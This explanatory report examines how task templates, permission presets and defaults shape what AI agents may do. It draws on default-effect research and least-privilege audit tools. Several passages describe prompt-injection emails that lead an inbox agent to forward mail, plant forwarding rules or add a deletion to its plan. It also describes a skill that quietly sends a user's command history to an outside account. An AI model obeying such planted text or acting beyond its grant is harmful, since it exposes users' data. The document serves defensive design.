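# How preset task templates and defaults shape the authority people give AI agents

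## What a task template is and how it gives an agent authority

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions in other software. For example, an agent with access to a cluttered inbox can move the messages, while a chatbot can only give advice. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a post on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, calls agents "software principals that reason, act, and reach into systems on our behalf". In security, a principal is anyone or anything that can hold access rights.

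A person can write an agent's job from scratch or start from a task template, which is a job with its instructions, tools and permissions already filled in. A preset is a named bundle of permission settings that a person picks as a whole, such as "Allow read actions". The menu is the list of available templates or presets, and the default is the setting that applies if the person changes nothing. The template author is whoever writes a template or sets its defaults, and can be a vendor, a company's administrator, a plugin developer or another user.

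### Tools, permissions and authority

The model can act on a mailbox only through tools, which are functions such as "search mail", "apply label" or "send message" that the surrounding program provides. The model writes a request that names a tool and fills in the details. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. A permission is a rule in the program that determines whether a request is carried out. UiPath's desktop agent, Delegate, gives each kind of action one of three settings: Allow (run it automatically), Ask (prompt the person first) or Block (refuse it).

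Unlike permissions, instructions don't limit what an agent can do. If a template says "never delete anything permanently", the model will probably comply, but it will still be able to delete. Anthropic makes this distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent: text in a prompt or an instruction file shapes what the model tries to do but doesn't change what the program allows. Anyone judging a template therefore has to read both the job description and the permission list.

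Agents need authority over accounts and files because they do their work in them. Sheasha (2026) recalls in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that testing Muse, Meta's consumer agent, was the first time the team had let unattended software use their inboxes, their calendars and a shell (a command line that can run other programs), "which didn't always work out as planned".

Credentials often allow an agent to do more than its task requires. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe an agent that receives the goal "fix grades and notify everyone" along with credentials for the live system. The agent discovers which grades to change, what values to enter, whom to notify and how to undo a mistake while it is running. Because the goal is so vague, the limits on what the agent can do come mostly from its credentials.

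Scope covers which actions an agent may take, on which data and accounts, for how long and up to what amount. Excess scope is the part the task does not need. Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the person asked for. An agent can overreach within a sensible scope, for instance by archiving the wrong messages, but excess scope gives it more ways to overreach, and usually worse ones.

### "Tidy my inbox": twelve permissions for a job that needs four

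In an invented example, a vendor offers a template called "Tidy my inbox" with the description "Sorts your mail, files what you have dealt with and drafts replies for you to check." The person connects one mail account, and the template grants the agent twelve permissions.

| Permission | Does the task need it? | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages | Yes | Working out what each message is about |
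| Apply labels | Yes | Sorting |
| Archive messages | Yes | Clearing the inbox without losing anything |
| Write drafts | Yes | Preparing replies for the person to check |
| Send messages | No | Writing to anyone in the person's name |
| Delete permanently | No | Destroying mail that archiving would have kept |
| Read contacts | No | Seeing details of people who never wrote |
| Edit contacts | No | Overwriting an address or a phone number |
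| Create forwarding rules | No | Copying future mail elsewhere, long after the tidying is over |
| Read the calendar | No | Learning where the person will be |
| Open links in messages | No | Loading pages that a sender controls |
| Save attachments to cloud storage | No | Putting private documents in a shared folder |

Each of the eight extra permissions has a plausible use. A template's author might include access to contacts so that the agent can tell friends from marketers, and permission to send mail because next year's version will answer routine messages by itself. But anyone can send the agent an email, and it reads whatever arrives. Sheasha's account of Muse assumes that an agent will sometimes be attacked through the data it reads. In this technique, known as prompt injection, an email contains text that the model mistakes for an instruction. Such an email can make an agent with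 the four permissions mislabel or hide mail or write an odd draft, while an agent with all twelve can be made to forward the mailbox to a stranger.

The template breaks the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, so that an accident or error does limited damage. UiPath similarly advises developers of add-on skills for Delegate not to request mouse and keyboard control for a skill that only reads files.

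The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A programmer can look up which files an ordinary program opens, but an agent's model picks its steps as it goes, so the template author has to estimate beforehand what the job will require. The inbox example is an easy case because the job described is writing drafts, which doesn't require sending them.

### The layers that fix an agent's scope

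The twelve permissions on the list are not yet the agent's scope. Six layers settle it between them.

The vendor default comes first and applies wherever nobody has chosen a different setting. Delegate, for example, reads files and searches the web without asking, but asks before it edits a file, clicks in an app or runs a command. Under defaults like these, the inbox agent would read email freely but stop to ask before sending any.

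In a workplace, an administrator's settings come next. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes separate controls for whether an app is available, which members may use it and which of its actions are available to them, among other things. An employer could remove permanent deletion for every agent in the company. Deletion would still appear on the "Tidy my inbox" list but would have no effect.

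The template adds its own permissions and can also change when the agent has to ask for approval. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that write or change something need human approval by default, but the agent's author can configure this. A template can also carry authority that its user lacks. Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions* warns that a shared agent has its own permissions, so the people using it can retrieve information from pages they can't open, and can edit those pages if the agent has write access. Its example is a finance team's "BudgetBot", which answers colleagues' questions from private budget documents.

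The person then picks a preset or changes individual settings. In ChatGPT, a setting for one connected account applies only to that connection, so someone can use stricter settings for a work mailbox than for a private one.

Once the agent is working, permission prompts appear, each asking the person to allow or deny one action. The available answers can cover much more than that action. When Claude Code shows a prompt for `npm test`, a command that runs a project's tests, the person can choose yes, no, "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", or yes with a switch to a mode that drops most prompts for the rest of the session. The asterisk stands for any text that follows, so the "don't ask again" answer also allows other commands that start with `npm test`.

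The last layer is remembered answers. An "always allow" turns a reply about one action into a standing rule, which is a decision made in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a whole kind of action. Claude Code saves such a rule to a settings file and applies it to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository, but an approval to edit files lapses when the session ends. Anthropic limits this somewhat by offering the "don't ask again" option only when the prompt can show everything the answer would allow. In the inbox example, one "always allow" on a harmless reply to the dentist could let the agent send every later message without anyone seeing it first.

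### Which layer overrides which

The layers do not rank in the order in which people meet them. For settings that take a single value, such as the mode a session starts in, Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* gives the ranking in Claude Code, highest first:

1. the organisation's managed settings
2. options typed on the command line, for one session
3. the person's own settings for this project
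4. the settings file that everyone on the project shares
5. the person's settings for all projects

The vendor default applies only if none of the five specifies a setting. The shared project file, the nearest thing here to a template, overrides a person's general preferences but not the preferences that person has recorded for that project.

Permission lists follow a different rule. Claude Code merges the lists from every level and checks them in a fixed order: bans, then "ask" rules, then grants. The first matching rule applies, even if a later one is more specific. A ban on deleting mail, set at any level, would therefore override a grant to delete newsletters. Because the lists merge, a short list of grants doesn't remove permissions granted elsewhere. Even if the inbox template granted only its four permissions, the agent could still send mail for a person whose earlier answers had allowed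 it. A template author who wants to narrow the agent's scope has to write bans.

Claude Code also treats restrictions and permissions differently when they come with somebody else's project. Bans and "ask" rules in the shared file apply at once, but grants take effect only after the person accepts a trust dialog that lists them. However, according to Anthropic's documentation, an extension the person has installed can approve a banned action if the session has neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login.

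In ChatGPT, too, a grant works only within the restrictions above it. A saved approval does not override the workspace's restrictions, OpenAI's safety protections or the permissions that the outside provider (the mail service, say) has granted. Switching an app from "Allow all actions" back to "Always ask" changes when ChatGPT asks for approval but leaves the provider's grant in place. To end the access, the person has to disconnect the account.

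### Four products in late 2026

Anthropic's November 2026 documentation for Claude Code describes six preset permission modes. Manual mode stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network access. The mode `acceptEdits` allows file edits in the working folder, and `plan` has the agent research and propose changes without making them. In auto mode, a second model serves as an automated reviewer, allowing or blocking the agent's actions in place of a person. It blocks actions that go beyond the request. Interactive sessions have started in auto mode since a change in 2026, although manual mode is still named `default` in the configuration. The mode `dontAsk` refuses any action that would have needed a prompt, and `bypassPermissions` skips the prompts, though bans still apply.

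As of the end of August 2026, ChatGPT's permissions apply to connected apps such as mail or file storage. The four presets are "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions". The standard menu for a whole account or workspace omits "Allow all actions", which may appear only for an individual app or connection. Prompts shown to members of managed workspaces also omit "Always allow".

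Microsoft's Agent 365 templates, in preview in mid-2026, come closest to task templates in the full sense. Microsoft says they define an agent's capabilities, identity and compliance settings. Once an administrator has approved the request, the user fills in a short form with the agent's icon, name, description, alias and domain. None of these fields changes what the agent may read or send. A separate catalogue, Microsoft's *Get started with scenario-based agents for real business scenarios*, offers ready-made agents such as "Plan My Day", which pulls together calendar, emails and tasks. Its entries describe the results users can expect but don't list permissions. In July 2026, the entry for another agent, "SME Finder", began with the opening lines of the "Plan My Day" description, apparently by mistake, so anyone choosing by description would have misunderstood what the agent was for.

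Muse went on sale to the general public in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that people choose which apps it connects to and whether it can send email or only read it. Muse checks with the person before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate system called Sentinel stands between the agent and the internet. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that Sentinel compares each outgoing action with existing policies and asks the user if none fits. Permissions can also be limited to one task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. These limits matter as much as the list of permitted actions, because permission to send email for one afternoon gives an agent much less authority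 than permission to send it indefinitely.

### Two open questions about presets

Whether a preset narrows or widens the authority people hand over depends on what it is compared with. "Tidy my inbox" grants three times the authority the task needs, but it might still grant less than the same person would have alone, since someone in a hurry may well connect the whole account and allow everything. Thousands of people can use the same template, so how carefully its author sets the permissions can determine whether they all grant too much.

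The other question is whether presets encourage people to rubber-stamp, or approve things without examining them. Choosing the inbox template means approving twelve things at once, and the prompts that follow a template choice can be so frequent that people stop reading them. Meta's executives told Axios they were mindful that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve by reflex. With fewer prompts, however, the preset has to define more of the agent's authority in advance.

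How much either question matters depends first on the keep rate, the share of people who leave a default unchanged. If nearly everyone who adds the "Tidy my inbox" template leaves its defaults unchanged, the template's author has in practice decided for them who may send their mail.

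## Estimating how many people will keep a default

Some people who keep a wide default setting would have chosen it anyway, so a high keep rate doesn't prove that the default changed anyone's decision. To isolate the default's influence, researchers measure the default effect, which is the share of people who end up with an option when it is preselected minus the share who end up with it when they have to select it themselves. Most of the evidence concerns decisions that long predate AI agents, especially organ donation and pensions.

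### Organ donors and pension savers

Johnson and Goldstein reported the classic experiment in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). They asked people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. One group would be donors unless they objected, a second would be donors only if they signed up, and a third had no default and had to answer. *In the Literature* (2005) gives the shares who agreed to donate as 82%, 42% and 79%, respectively.

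The donor default therefore had a keep rate of 82% and a default effect of 40 points. But answers from the third group, which had no default, suggest that most people were willing to donate if asked. Compared with that group, the donation rate was 3 points higher under the donor default, which was not a significant difference, and 37 points lower under the non-donor default. A narrow default in a template could likewise keep people from granting permissions they would grant if asked. Without a group that has no default, a designer can't tell whether the wide default is increasing grants or the narrow one is reducing them.

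Differences between countries are even larger. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, cite a gap of nearly 60 percentage points in donor registration between countries that presume consent and those that require people to opt in. Registering does not always lead to donation. Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, found significantly more actual donations under presumed consent, but *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) describes the consent rule as one factor among many and stresses that hospitals also need the infrastructure to procure organs.

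The standard reference on pension defaults is Madrian and Shea's 2001 study of a company that began enrolling new hires in its retirement plan automatically. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) gives the result as 86% participation with automatic enrolment and 50% without it. The gap depends on when one measures it. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows in a graph that, among workers who had to sign up for themselves, about 55% had joined by their second month and 80% by their twentieth.

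### Why people leave defaults alone

People keep defaults partly because changing them takes effort. The late joiners in the pension graph apparently wanted the plan but took more than a year to get round to it. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by the economist Choukhmane in which opting in or out costs an employee the equivalent of $250. That cost, together with job turnover and the rules on employers' contributions, explains why automatically enrolled workers stay in and why the others join late. Filling in forms can't account for most of the cost, so it presumably includes the effort of working out what to do.

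Experiments give mixed evidence on whether effort leads people to keep defaults. Johnson and Goldstein's participants could change their answer with one mouse click, so physical effort can explain little of that 40-point gap. White and colleagues cite an experiment by Van Gestel and colleagues in which reducing people's mental capacity to deliberate did not make them choose the default more often. But cutting the time available had a large effect in White and colleagues' own experiments, discussed below.

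People also read a default as advice. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving and concluded that a policymaker's choice of default can reveal their attitude, and that people take the default as the recommended course. If so, defaults should have less effect when people distrust whoever set them. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, cite a study by Tannenbaum and colleagues that found this. A person who adds "Tidy my inbox" may therefore assume that the vendor thinks sending mail is a normal part of tidying, even if the template's author just never removed that permission.

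The third mechanism is the reference point. People tend to judge a change against what they already have, and they weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel tested this in 2010 by arbitrarily labelling one policy option the "status quo", and the label alone made the option more attractive. If a template switches on access to contacts, turning it off looks like giving up a feature, but if the template leaves it off, the same access looks like an extra that needs a reason.

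### The average effect and the spread around it

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. They included only studies that compared opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice, and their search ended in May 2017. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so studies with different outcomes can be averaged together. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, preselecting an option raised the share of people who chose it by an average of 27.24 percentage points.

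The results behind this average vary widely. Forty-six datasets show a significant positive effect, ten show no significant effect and two show a significant negative one. About 98% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. One of the failures is relevant to any choice that people find worrying. When researchers asked parents about vaccinating their sons against HPV, 75% accepted when they had to opt in and only 52% when they had to opt out.

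To explain the differences, Jachimowicz and colleagues first compared the studies' characteristics. Effects were 0.73 standard deviations larger for consumer purchases and apparently smaller for environmental choices. The researchers detected no difference between field and laboratory studies, online and paper studies, or studies with and without real money at stake. Two trained raters then scored how strongly each default conveyed advice, saved effort or looked like the status quo. Effects were about 0.32 larger for each point of implied advice, on a scale from 0 to 2, and about 0.31 larger for defaults that looked like the status quo.

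The meta-analysis found that the effort of switching made no difference to the default's effect, but this is weak evidence because few of the studies varied that effort. In real use, it varies a great deal. Chile, for example, once replaced a tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. Even with all these factors in the model, sampling error could explain only about 8% of the remaining variation, so the studies still differed for reasons the model doesn't capture. A template designer can expect the default in a consumer product from a trusted vendor to fall towards the upper end of the range of effects, but the meta-analysis doesn't support a much more precise forecast.

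### The dispute over publication bias

Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, so an average of published studies can be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this using trim-and-fill, which adds the studies that seem to be missing from a lopsided plot of results. They found, if anything, a shortage of large effects, and the correction raised the average to 0.80. This is only somewhat reassuring, because trim-and-fill may not fix an inflated average. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes a comparison of 15 psychology topics in which the meta-analyses averaged nearly three times the effect that preregistered replications found. Trim-and-fill and two other corrections did little to close the gap.

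The argument became heated over a larger meta-analysis, in which Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges (changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open). The corrected version of their paper gives an average effect of d = 0.43 across all nudges; the first version gave 0.62 for defaults. They reported moderate publication bias and acknowledged that severe bias would reduce the overall average to almost nothing.

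In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) considered the bias severe. They averaged over many statistical models. Some estimate how much more likely a study is to be published if its result is significant, while others use the tendency of small, imprecise studies to report larger effects. The overall estimate fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For "structure" nudges, the group that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study. The intervals for both adjusted structure estimates start at zero and extend beyond 0.4, so the data are compatible with either no average effect or a fairly large one.

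In a second reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) estimated the corrected overall average at about zero, but made an exception for defaults. In their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues defended their title but wrote that in hindsight they would change it to "No Overall Evidence" to avoid confusion. They had not shown that all nudges are ineffective, though they estimated that only 21.5% of the effects exceed d = 0.3. The blog Data Colada argued that both the raw and corrected averages are meaningless because the studies have too little in common.

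Recent work has advanced the debate over how well nudges work without settling it. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses and found that the mean effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, but their data mix nudges with incentives and other methods. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traces the near-zero averages to an assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Because 91% of the published estimates are positive, that assumption implies that many negative ones went unpublished. The published record would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. Even under the critics' own models, effects in the intended direction average between 0.26 and 0.44.

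*Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) reports that p-hacking, or reworking an analysis until the result becomes significant, may have offset about 54% of the bias from selective publication in the nudge data. This is possibly because p-hacking got studies of small effects into print that journals would otherwise have rejected.

The safest reading is that defaults work better than most nudges and that 27 points is probably too high for an average.

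### Long-run effects on saving

Even without publication bias, a default's initial effect can mostly disappear within a few years. Choi and colleagues studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early studies did, gives a gain in saving of 2.6% of income. When they followed people through contribution changes, job moves and withdrawals, the gain was 0.6%.

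Some of the reasons are specific to pensions, such as people cashing out when they leave a job, but two others could apply to agents. People without the automatic policy raised their contributions on their own, so the comparison group caught up. And many people rejected the default once it began to cost them something. An early study estimated that about 85% of people accepted automatic increases, largely by counting who had opted out before the first increase was due. In 21 plans where Choi and colleagues could observe people's choices, 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Figures from Vanguard, a large plan administrator, are higher and steadier, at 60% to 63%. Choi and colleagues suggest that the increase dates may have been more noticeable to employees in their sample.

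Anyone estimating how many people will keep a template's default should count again after some weeks of use, because a count from the day of set-up includes everyone who hasn't yet noticed what the setting does.

### Two seconds on a set-up screen

White and colleagues suspected that many default effects depend on haste, as when taxi passengers accept a suggested tip because they have a flight to catch. They gave online participants a ten-cent bonus and asked whether they would donate it to charity. The default was to donate the money for some participants and to keep it for others. In three of the four main experiments, half the participants had two seconds to decide and the rest had as long as they liked.

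| Time to decide | Donated when donating was the default | Donated when keeping the money was the default | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | 78% | 33% | 45 points |
| Longer | 61% | 51% | 10 points |

These figures are pooled from all their studies, which had 2,359 participants. The last experiment, which White and colleagues preregistered and ran on a representative US sample, found no significant difference with unlimited time (66% against 64%). Time pressure had more effect on people who didn't know about the limit, and those who knew seem to have guarded against the default a little.

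In one experiment, decisions in the two-second condition took 2.0 seconds on average, so many participants may have run out of time before they could switch. The "longer" decisions averaged only about six seconds, and only ten cents was at stake. Two earlier studies, in which people took between 20 seconds and five minutes, found that time made no difference. Haste also cannot explain the pension results, since employees have weeks to decide.

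There is also a theoretical objection. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review, reports that a person's susceptibility to nudges depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately. The two findings are compatible if the time limit works by removing the chance to switch rather than by changing how people think.

Set-up screens for agents rarely have a time limit, but people often reach them in the middle of another task. A vendor that records how long people spend on the screen can calculate the keep rate separately for those who took two seconds, which is too short to read twelve permissions, and those who took thirty. If nearly all of the fast group keep the wide setting and far fewer of the slow group do, the overall keep rate mostly reflects hurry. The comparison isn't conclusive, since people who are happy with a setting also move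 on quickly.

### The same template with five different effects

Suppose 10,000 people add "Tidy my inbox", and 4,000 of them would switch on permission to send messages if it started off. If the vendor starts it on instead, then with the 27-point average from Jachimowicz and colleagues, 6,700 people would have the permission, 2,700 of them only because the vendor preselected it.

One way to correct the 27 points for bias is to reduce them in the same proportion as Maier and colleagues' estimates for structure nudges. A drop from 0.58 to 0.23 leaves about 11 points, and a drop from 0.58 to 0.12 leaves about 6. White and colleagues' results provide two more cases.

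| Assumed default effect | Extra people who can have mail sent in their name | Keep rate if the permission starts on |
|---|---|---|
| 45 points (White and colleagues, two seconds) | 4,500 | 85% |
| 27 points (Jachimowicz and colleagues) | 2,700 | 67% |
| 11 points (Maier and colleagues, most precise results) | 1,100 | 51% |
| 10 points (White and colleagues, longer time) | 1,000 | 50% |
| 6 points (Maier and colleagues, all results) | 600 | 46% |

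The corrected rows are rough because structure nudges include techniques other than defaults, and the intervals around the two corrected estimates range from no extra people to more than 2,000. Still, the decision may not depend on which row is right. The task doesn't need permission to send, so leaving 600 people exposed to a forged message is already a large risk to take for a preselected box.

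A vendor can replace the borrowed figures with its own by switching the permission on for a random half of new users and comparing the two halves later. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, the usual standard, the vendor would need about 50 people in each half for a 27-point shift and about 1,100 for a 6-point shift. The test is worth running because Jachimowicz and colleagues note that people who design choices are often poor at predicting how strong a default will be.

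### What may not carry over to agents

The search for the 58 datasets ended in 2017, so none can include an agent built on a modern language model. The most obvious difference is how often people use one. They see an organ-donor form once in several years, but an agent may run every day. An agent with a narrow default keeps stopping to ask permission, and each prompt encourages the person to widen its scope. An agent with a wide default doesn't interrupt, so the person has no occasion to narrow it. If that is how it works, the share of people keeping a narrow default will fall over the weeks while the share keeping a wide one holds steady, and a single keep rate for both would be wrong. The pension data fit this loosely, since people dropped the automatic increases when the increases took money from their pay.

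Many users of coding agents are experts, and evidence from medicine suggests that defaults influence experts too. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (2026) pooled 37 studies of nudges that prompt clinicians to talk with patients about what they want from treatment. The nudges roughly quadrupled the odds of such a conversation. However, a new study's result would be expected to fall anywhere between a large reduction and a 47-fold increase, and none of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias. Expert programmers may also lack expertise in permission settings. Someone who can predict exactly what a shell command will do may never have looked at which rules allow the agent to run it.

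People may be more likely to change a default when they can see the harm it causes. Someone who registers as an organ donor by default never experiences a bad result, and someone who saves too little finds out decades later. When an agent archives the wrong messages, its owner can see the mistake the same afternoon and may well tighten the settings. But some dangerous failures are harder to see. If an attacker plants a forwarding rule, copies of the mail leave without any sign in the inbox, so the owner has no reason to revisit the permission that made it possible.

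## Comparing what a template grants with what the task needs

People may never notice a permission that an attacker is using, so whoever writes or approves a template should look for excess scope before release. The comparison takes four steps:

1. List the actions the task requires, working from the template's description.
2. Find the narrowest available permission that allows each action.
3. List everything the template actually grants.
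4. Count the permissions that the task doesn't need, and weigh each by the harm it could do.

Granting the narrowest authority involves more than choosing the right tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) names five levels at which to define least privilege: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the details of the request (such as the recipient or the amount), how much data the tool returns, and how much authority a helper agent receives. An inbox template could include the right tools and still grant too much by letting the agent read fifteen years of mail when it only needs to sort last week's.

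### Auditing "Tidy my inbox"

The task needs only reading, labelling, archiving and writing drafts, so eight of the template's twelve permissions are excess.

A count gives all eight permissions equal weight. To judge how serious each one is, an auditor can ask whether the action it allows is hard to undo, whether it spends money, whether it reaches outsiders and whether it exposes private data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses four similar categories for rules that people without a software background could set themselves: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. None of the eight allowed actions spends money directly, so the table omits that question.

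| Excess permission | Hard to undo? | Reaches outsiders? | Exposes private data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Create forwarding rules | Yes, once mail has left | Yes | Yes |
| Open links in messages | Yes | Yes | Yes, since a web address can carry text out |
| Save attachments to cloud storage | Usually not | If the folder is shared | Yes |
| Delete permanently | Yes | No | No |
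| Edit contacts | Often | No | No |
| Read contacts | No | No | Yes |
| Read the calendar | No | No | Yes |

It is safer to first remove permissions for actions that are both hard to undo and visible to outsiders, then permissions for anything else that is hard to undo. Adding up the yeses would give permanent deletion the same score as reading the calendar, although deletion could empty the mailbox.

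The risk of granting a permission also depends on what else the agent can do. Reading mail is necessary for this task and exposes more private data than anything in the table, but the agent can move that data out of the mailbox only if it can also send or forward mail, open links, or save to a shared folder.

The comparison should also cover how long the access lasts. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each action correctly and maintaining least privilege for as long as a grant lasts. If someone uses the template to clear out a mailbox once and the agent can still read it a year later, even the four permissions the task needed have become excess scope.

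### Why permissions don't line up with tasks

The second step, finding the narrowest permission, often fails because services define permissions around their own functions, not around users' tasks. In Gmail, the permission that lets an outside program label or archive messages, `gmail.modify`, also lets it send them, so a template author can't get the four inbox permissions without also getting permission to send. The best available fix is to accept the wider permission and leave the "send message" tool out of the program around the model. The agent then can't send messages, but the program still has permission to, so a later update that adds the tool would widen the agent's scope without new consent from the person.

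Many services grant such permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in another on a person's behalf without their password. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a working draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, describes what OAuth's ordinary permissions can't express. A permission is either granted or not, with no standard way to add a limit such as "no more than 100 papers per hour" or a condition such as "only at 7 a.m. on weekdays". There is also no standard way to cancel everything connected with one task. OAuth doesn't cover access to a computer's own files. In one of the draft's examples, someone asks an agent to clean up a downloads folder. The job needs permission to read and delete files in that folder, but developers often install such agents with the user's full rights because no standard connects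 the request to a narrower grant.

Tool names are also a problem because they tend to describe a technical operation and leave out its consequence. Yan tested how well automatic methods can identify these consequences. Yan selected 120 of 538 tools from 36 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to agents. The selection deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools. Three people independently labelled what each tool could do, such as read, delete, send or spend, using only its name, description and accepted inputs. A tool could have several labels. Yan then compared the results of four methods with the human labels.

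| Method | How it labels a tool | All labels match | Main label matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Interprets the name, description and inputs | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keyword matching | Looks for action words | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Most similar tool | Copies the labels of the tool with the most similar text | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| Broad permission levels | Assigns "read", "write" or "admin" and expands that into labels | 16.7% | 75.8% |

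The broad levels usually showed a tool's main action but rarely all its consequences, because each level groups different actions together. A person who sees that a template has "write" access to mail can't tell whether it will archive messages or destroy them.

The language model's 72.5% is slightly high because Yan had used 20 of the 120 tools to refine its instructions. On the other 100, all labels matched for 69.0%. Yan also simulated a ban on each kind of action. With the model's labels, the bans let through 14% of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Referring the model's low-confidence answers to a person changed these figures to 11% and 7%. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels across runs. The labels for ten clear tools did not change.

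Yan concludes that the mapper is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself. It would be more useful for a pre-release audit, where a person can correct its labels for a dozen tools in a few minutes. But neither the model nor the human labellers saw the tools run, so both could have mislabelled a tool with a misleading description.

### Computing a smaller set of permissions

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, automate the comparison for services that use OAuth. Their system first reads each service's documentation to learn which functions each permission allows. If everything that one permission allows is also allowed by another, the system ranks the first as narrower. When a request comes in, the agent submits a plan that lists the functions it expects to call, and a solver looks for the cheapest set of permissions that covers the plan:

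minimise the sum of cost(*v*) × *x*(*v*) over all permissions *v*

Here *x*(*v*) is 1 if the agent receives permission *v* and 0 if it does not. Every function in the plan must be covered by at least one permission the agent receives. The weight of a permission is the number of functions it allows.

Choosing the narrowest permission for each function separately would be simpler, but it can allow more functions than necessary. Suppose one permission covers labelling and four other functions, another covers archiving and four different ones, and a third covers both labelling and archiving plus four others. Choosing separately would select the first two permissions, which together allow ten functions. The third covers both labelling and archiving but allows only six functions in total. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 functions can be authorised in more than one way.

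A permission's name is also a poor guide to its breadth. Zhu and colleagues found that Google Calendar's permission to read public events allows more functions than its permission to read events. It also covers fewer events, which a count of functions does not capture. The cost measure has the same weakness as a plain count of the inbox permissions, because it gives deleting a message no more weight than reading one. The solver accepts other weights, so a template author could weight sending and deleting more heavily, but a different weighting can produce a different "smallest" set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope relies on its cost model to choose among the remaining options and does not discuss whether the best solution is unique.

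Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They also asked language models to pick the permissions. The proprietary models of 2025 matched the solver's answer in 70–83% of cases and the open ones in 20–34%. When the proprietary models erred, they usually allowed too much. GPT 5 allowed 3% to 12% more functions than necessary on average, depending on how complex the request was, while the open model Qwen 3 allowed more than twice as many as necessary in the hardest setting.

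Zhu and colleagues found six connectors already in use that had excess permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions for 50 functions, though 32 would have covered everything it offered. The extra permissions let it modify and delete emails, although the interface described its abilities as read-only. Claude's Gmail connector requested no excess permissions, but Claude's Notion and Google file-storage connectors did. The findings date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

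The system's main limitation is that it finds the smallest set of permissions for a plan that the agent itself writes. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a person asks for a reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so the solver works out the permissions for the longer plan and prompts the person to approve them. The attack fails only if the person refuses. A carefully written task template can hold the agent to less authority here than permissions worked out during the task, because the template's author can list the necessary actions before any hostile email arrives.

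*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) studies skills, which are reusable bundles of instructions and scripts for agents and closely resemble task templates. It counts an action as over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it or if the agent can complete the task without it. One real skill, "deep-work", tracks a person's working sessions and charts them. It also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the computer and its command history.

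SkillScope finds such actions by mapping everything a skill's instructions and code can do and flagging whatever seems out of line with the skill's stated purpose. It then generates requests that would lead the agent to the suspicious action and runs each one twice, once normally and once with the action removed. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still did what the user wanted. Testing many requests matters because the same action can be legitimate for one and excessive for another. For example, sending a report to a server is fine if the user asked to share it, but not if the user asked for a local summary.

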